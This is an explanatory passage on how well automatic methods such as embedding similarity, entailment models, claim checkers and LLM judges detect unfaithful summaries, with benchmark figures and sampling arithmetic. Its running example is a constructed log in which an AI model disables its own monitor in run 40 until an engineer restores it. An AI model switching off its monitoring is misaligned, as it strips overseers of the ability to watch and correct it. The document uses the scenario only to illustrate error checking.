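*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used language models to identify incidents in which people had relied too much on an AI system. In a sample of 100, the models' labels matched one author's in 78 cases (kappa 0.53). These results are weak evidence of the quality of a written summary, because a model can classify an incident correctly and still describe its cause or timeline incorrectly.

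## Other ways to check content, and how they fare

Because overlap scores so often miss a wrong cause or figure, researchers have built methods that compare meanings or check statements against the source. These methods need the same test as ROUGE and BLEU, which is how well their verdicts agree with those of people who have read the source. Here is a constructed log, followed by a summary of it:

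> The monitor stayed on in runs 1 to 39. The model disabled it in run 40, and an engineer switched it back on after nine minutes.

> The model disabled the monitor in run 40. It stayed off for 19 minutes.

The first sentence of the summary is true and the second is false.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and its training places texts with similar meanings close together. Programs usually measure the closeness of two vectors u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

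$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

BERTScore compares two texts word by word. It gives each word a vector that depends on the surrounding words, pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. It can therefore give credit for matching "disabled" with "switched off", which an overlap score would not.

The same tolerance hides errors. "It stayed off for 19 minutes" and "It stayed off for nine minutes" have very similar embeddings because they share a topic and nearly all their words. Oliva and colleagues note that two sentences with opposite meanings can have similar vectors if they differ only by a negating word. In the study of hotel highlights, BERTScore was a slightly worse indicator of invented statements than word overlap, and whole-sentence vectors were far worse. These findings give little support for using embedding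 similarity to check faithfulness.

*CHI* compares names, relations and quantities separately, which helps with checking figures. However, it accepts numbers within 5% of each other to allow for rounding, so it could pass a summary in which the monitor stayed on for 40 runs when the log records 39.

### Entailment and question answering

A source entails a sentence if a reader who accepts the source would conclude that the sentence is true. Entailment models learn to estimate this from labelled pairs of texts. SummaC compares each sentence of a summary with every sentence of the source. Its simplest version keeps the best match for each summary sentence and averages the results. According to *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026), AlignScore does the same with overlapping chunks of about 350 tokens, using a model trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks. For a summary of m sentences s<sub>j</sub>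 and a source divided into pieces d<sub>i</sub>, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_i\, e(d_i, s_j)$$

where e is the model's estimate that the piece supports the sentence. If the true sentence about run 40 gets 0.95 and the false one gets 0.05, the summary scores 0.50. With eight more true sentences it would score 0.86, so one false sentence matters less in a longer summary, as one wrong word does with ROUGE-L. Reporting the lowest sentence score avoids this, but then a single mistake by the model condemns a good summary.

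Entailment models' scores also change with wording. For *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite summaries of stories, legal judgments and scientific papers without changing their meaning. AlignScore dropped sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased or shortened the legal summaries. Equivalent negations, such as "did not stay on" for "stayed off", lowered the scores from several metrics, including UniEval on all three kinds of text. Only a program checked that the rewrites kept their meaning, so some of the lower scores may have been deserved.

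The amount of context also affected the score. For the original legal summaries, AlignScore rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when the researchers added two neighbouring sentences on each side of the retrieved evidence. A fixed pass mark would therefore mean little without the retrieval settings.

A question-answering check turns the summary's statements into questions, answers them from both the summary and its source, and compares the answers. For example, "How long was the monitor off?" gives 19 minutes from the summary and nine from the log, which exposes the error. The method can fail if the program asks a poor question, answers it wrongly, or treats "nine" and "9" as different. There is little recent evidence on how closely these checks match human judgements of faithfulness, and the broadest comparison below does not include a check of this kind.

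### Checking one claim at a time

FActScore uses a language model to split a text into single-fact statements, checks each against a trusted source, and reports the share that the source supports. The example claims that the model disabled the monitor, that this happened in run 40, and that the monitor stayed off for 19 minutes. The log supports two of these three claims. Unlike a similarity score, this check identifies the statement that needs correcting. MiniCheck is a family of smaller models, trained largely on artificial examples, that do only the checking step.

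Splitting a text into claims can remove context needed to understand them. From "It stayed off for 19 minutes" alone, a reader can't tell what stayed off. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected claims from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and showed a language model each claim without its document. The model classed about 42% as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including "This is not considered overpopulation." Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, cite earlier work in which rewriting claims to stand alone barely improved accuracy.

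The source can also lose context, because some checkers accept only short inputs. The program then cuts a long document into chunks and tests the claim against each one. Godbole and Jia ran the same MiniCheck model with and without chunking. Chunking made it reject more claims whose words were spread across distant parts of the document. True statements about how an incident developed often depend on evidence spread out like this.

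### LLM judges and their own output

An LLM judge receives the source, the summary and an instruction, such as to find any statement the source does not support. It can read the whole summary in context and explain its verdict. Such judges have had mixed results on hotel texts, code and situation reports. Another problem arises when the judge also wrote the text.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on tasks where a program could determine whether an answer met each requirement. They compared how often a judge passed requirements that its own answers had failed with how often it did so for unrelated models. On coding problems, GPT-5 passed its own failures about 20 times as often. Its verdicts were still 97% accurate overall, so the ratio is probably large partly because it rarely passed other models'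 failures. On simple formatting instructions, only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically significant bias. A majority vote of five judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

A judge may often approve its own answers for reasons other than bias. Its answers may be better, which is why *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores with independent ones. A judge that misunderstood a question when answering it may also misunderstand it when marking. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference they measured, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. But on general chat requests, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers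 23 percentage points more than other models' inferior ones.

The cause makes little practical difference to someone checking a safety document, because a model that wrote a false sentence after misreading the log may misread it again when it judges the document. A judge from a different developer is a better choice than a related model, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family.

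### How often the checkers agree with people

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested many of these methods on four collections of summaries that people had labelled for faithfulness. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries that a method accepted and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejected. Guessing gives 50%. The AggreFact summaries come from systems older than ChatGPT, and those in the other three come from large language models.

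| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, whole summary | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 58.3 |
| AlignScore, claim by claim | 73.9 | 67.9 | 56.1 | 62.8 | 65.2 |
| MiniCheck 7B, whole summary | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| MiniCheck 7B, claim by claim | 74.3 | 73.3 | 76.9 | 60.1 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole summary | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |
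| GPT-4o, claim by claim | 75.9 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 65.3 | 73.0 |

GPT-4o had the highest average in this comparison, at 77.4%. Splitting the summary into claims helped AlignScore considerably but lowered the averages of the two stronger checkers. The low FaithBench figures are not typical of ordinary summaries, because its creators chose articles on which existing detectors disagreed, and GPT-4o was one of those detectors. Newer judges would probably score higher on all four collections.

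Tamber and colleagues raised the best FaithBench result to 84.0% by showing the judge, o3-mini, human annotations of nine other summaries of the same article. This could help a company that summarises the same document repeatedly, but it would not help with a new accident log, which has no annotated summaries.

A balanced accuracy of 77% is less useful than it sounds when errors are uncommon. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 summaries contain an error, and that the checker is right about 77% of both the good and the bad ones. It flags 77 bad summaries and 437 good ones, so only 15% of its warnings are justified, and it misses 23 errors. The flagged share is 25.7%, five times the true error rate. If the checker catches a share h of bad summaries and wrongly flags a share f of good ones, a researcher can estimate the true rate p from the flagged share q:

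$$p = \frac{q-f}{h-f} = \frac{0.257-0.23}{0.77-0.23} = 0.05$$

The estimate depends heavily on f. If the true value of f were 0.20 instead of 0.23, the same flagged share would imply an error rate of 10%. Godbole and Jia found that checkers overestimated error rates on some collections and underestimated them on others. They recommend checking a metric against human labels in each new field before relying on it.

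Checkers with similar average accuracy can still flag different claims. GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck 7B had almost the same balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 collections of labelled claims. But on five of the 14 datasets into which Godbole and Jia divided the benchmark, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one checker were flagged by both. Two engineers using different checkers could therefore investigate mostly different sentences.

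These checkers are meant to replace ROUGE, but word overlap affects them too, though less severely. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by ROUGE-2 precision against the source and found that all five of their checkers had trouble with false claims that copied much of the source's wording. For summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of these. They also wrongly rejected more true claims when the wording was new.

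The benchmark may reward this habit. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, examined 24,100 explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote for its verdicts on LLM-AggreFact, and found that in most of them the model simply located a matching passage. They had discarded the 21% of examples on which the model's verdict differed from the label. Those examples were probably harder, so the study may understate how much reasoning the benchmark requires. As an example of a failure, they describe MiniCheck 7B rejecting "Water boils at 100C" because the document gave the temperature as 212F.

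### Errors in the human labels

Some apparent mistakes by checkers are mistakes in the labels. Seo and colleagues had people re-examine the claims on which automatic checkers most plausibly disagreed with the original label. Of 1,749 claims, 117 (6.7%) had the wrong label and another 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims, MiniCheck 7B fell from second to fifth among nine models. A lead of a few points on a benchmark like this can therefore be an artefact of its labels.

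Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, also rechecked labels in SummEval and QAGS-C, another set of news summaries. Two people reviewed summaries on which the original label, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not all agree. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C and 55 of 63 on SummEval. With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%.

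That gain is probably overstated. The reviewers were two of the researchers, they saw the models' explanations before deciding, and they worked without a shared definition of a hallucination. If they still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote that included the two models' answers settled the label. Nobody rechecked the summaries on which the models agreed with the old label, so any errors they shared remained. The study is good evidence that the old labels contain mistakes, but weaker evidence that the models are nearly perfect.

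People who label a whole summary may also overlook a single false sentence. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) used five language models to judge summaries sentence by sentence on four benchmarks. Although one unsupported sentence in principle makes a summary unfaithful, the human labels on two benchmarks followed the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the lowest verdict for all five models. On the other two benchmarks, they did so for three of the five. The researchers then checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. A metric can therefore match human labels well partly because it gives little weight to the same isolated errors, which may be important in a safety document.

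### Omissions and wrong sources

Checking a summary's statements against the source has the same weakness as overlap precision. A summary that mentions only runs 1 to 39 should pass every such check, because it has no sentence about the event in run 40 to check.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured this blind spot with medical consultation notes. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and tested whether eight LLM judge designs gave the flawed note a lower score. Random guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not solve the problem.

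Detection improved when the program first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but it still missed most of the notes with omissions. One version found 24.6% of them and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another, which did everything in a single prompt, found 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2%.

Researchers are also trying other ways to decide what a summary should contain. In *OmitEHR*, Lin (2026) trained a model on past summaries by clinicians to flag important sentences missing from a new one. It costs between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary, but it may overlook a new kind of hazard that wasn't relevant to the earlier summaries. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) changes a fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the likelihood a language model assigns to the summary. If changing "disabled" to "left on" hardly affects the likelihood,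 the summary probably omits that event. Someone still has to choose which facts to test.

A faithful summary of a wrong source passes every check described so far. One prompt tested in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tells a model to report only what a document states, without judging whether it is true. A model that follows this instruction will accurately repeat a false log entry, and a checker that compares the summary with the log should pass it. If the engineer recorded nine minutes but the monitor's clock shows 90, finding the error requires checking the clock.

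References can be wrong as well. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. Their standard was strict, because a good note can leave out some of what a patient said.

### Whether readers get what they need

A summary can be accurate and fairly complete without telling readers what they need to know. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people, including researchers, nurses and students, to submit questions from their own work. For each question, two language models wrote four summaries of relevant research abstracts, two of them tailored to the reader's background. The readers then chose between pairs of summaries, or rejected both, based on what they needed to know.

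Across 420 comparisons, no type of metric agreed with the readers much better than chance. Krippendorff's α, which is 0 at chance level, was 0.12 for ROUGE-2, −0.03 for BERTScore, and −0.01 or 0.05 for FActScore, depending on which model did the checking. The highest of about 30 results was 0.17, for the question-answering metric SummaQA, and because it was the highest, it probably overstates how well that metric agrees with readers. For ratings by two LLM judges, α ranged from −0.18 to 0.16.

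The test was unfair to ROUGE and BERTScore because the references were only the papers' titles. The judges, Llama 3.3 70B and the small Prometheus 7B, were also far from the strongest available. FActScore's result is easier to interpret, since it checks whether a source supports a summary's claims and was not designed to measure whether those claims answer a reader's question. An engineer repairing a valve and a manager deciding whether to reopen a plant need different facts from the same accident log. To test an incident summary, evaluators could have each of them make their decision from it, then compare the result with a decision based on the full log.

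### Checking a random sample by hand

People can also check a random sample of claims against the source. If a share p of all claims is wrong, the probability that n random claims contain no error is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

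The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Finding no errors in 300 claims puts the error rate below about 1%, while finding none in 30 only puts it below about 10%. One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the claims are a random sample of all those the result will apply to. A sample taken from short, simple reports would not cover long ones, and a new model or prompt needs a new sample. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but a model that misreads one log may get many claims about it wrong. If the claims in each report are either all right or all wrong, 300 claims from 30 reports provide only as much information as 30 independent claims, and the limit returns to 10%. Finally, the calculation assumes that checkers catch every error. If they catch 80%, the limit for 300 claims with no errors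 found is 1.25%.

A low error rate per claim can still leave many documents with errors. If 1% of claims are wrong, independently of one another, about 40% of reports with 50 claims contain at least one error. The sample also can't be used to measure omissions, since it consists only of claims that the summaries made. To measure omissions, people can draw important facts at random from the sources and look for each one in the summary.

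Severe errors need a separate check because they may be too rare to appear in the sample. If one claim in 2,000 contains an error that could injure someone, a random sample of 300 claims has an 86% chance of containing none. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 claims without a severe error. It is usually more practical to check every claim of the kinds where an error would be most dangerous, such as those about the cause of an accident, a safety limit or whether a hazard remains. Planting a few known errors among these claims would show how often checkers miss one.
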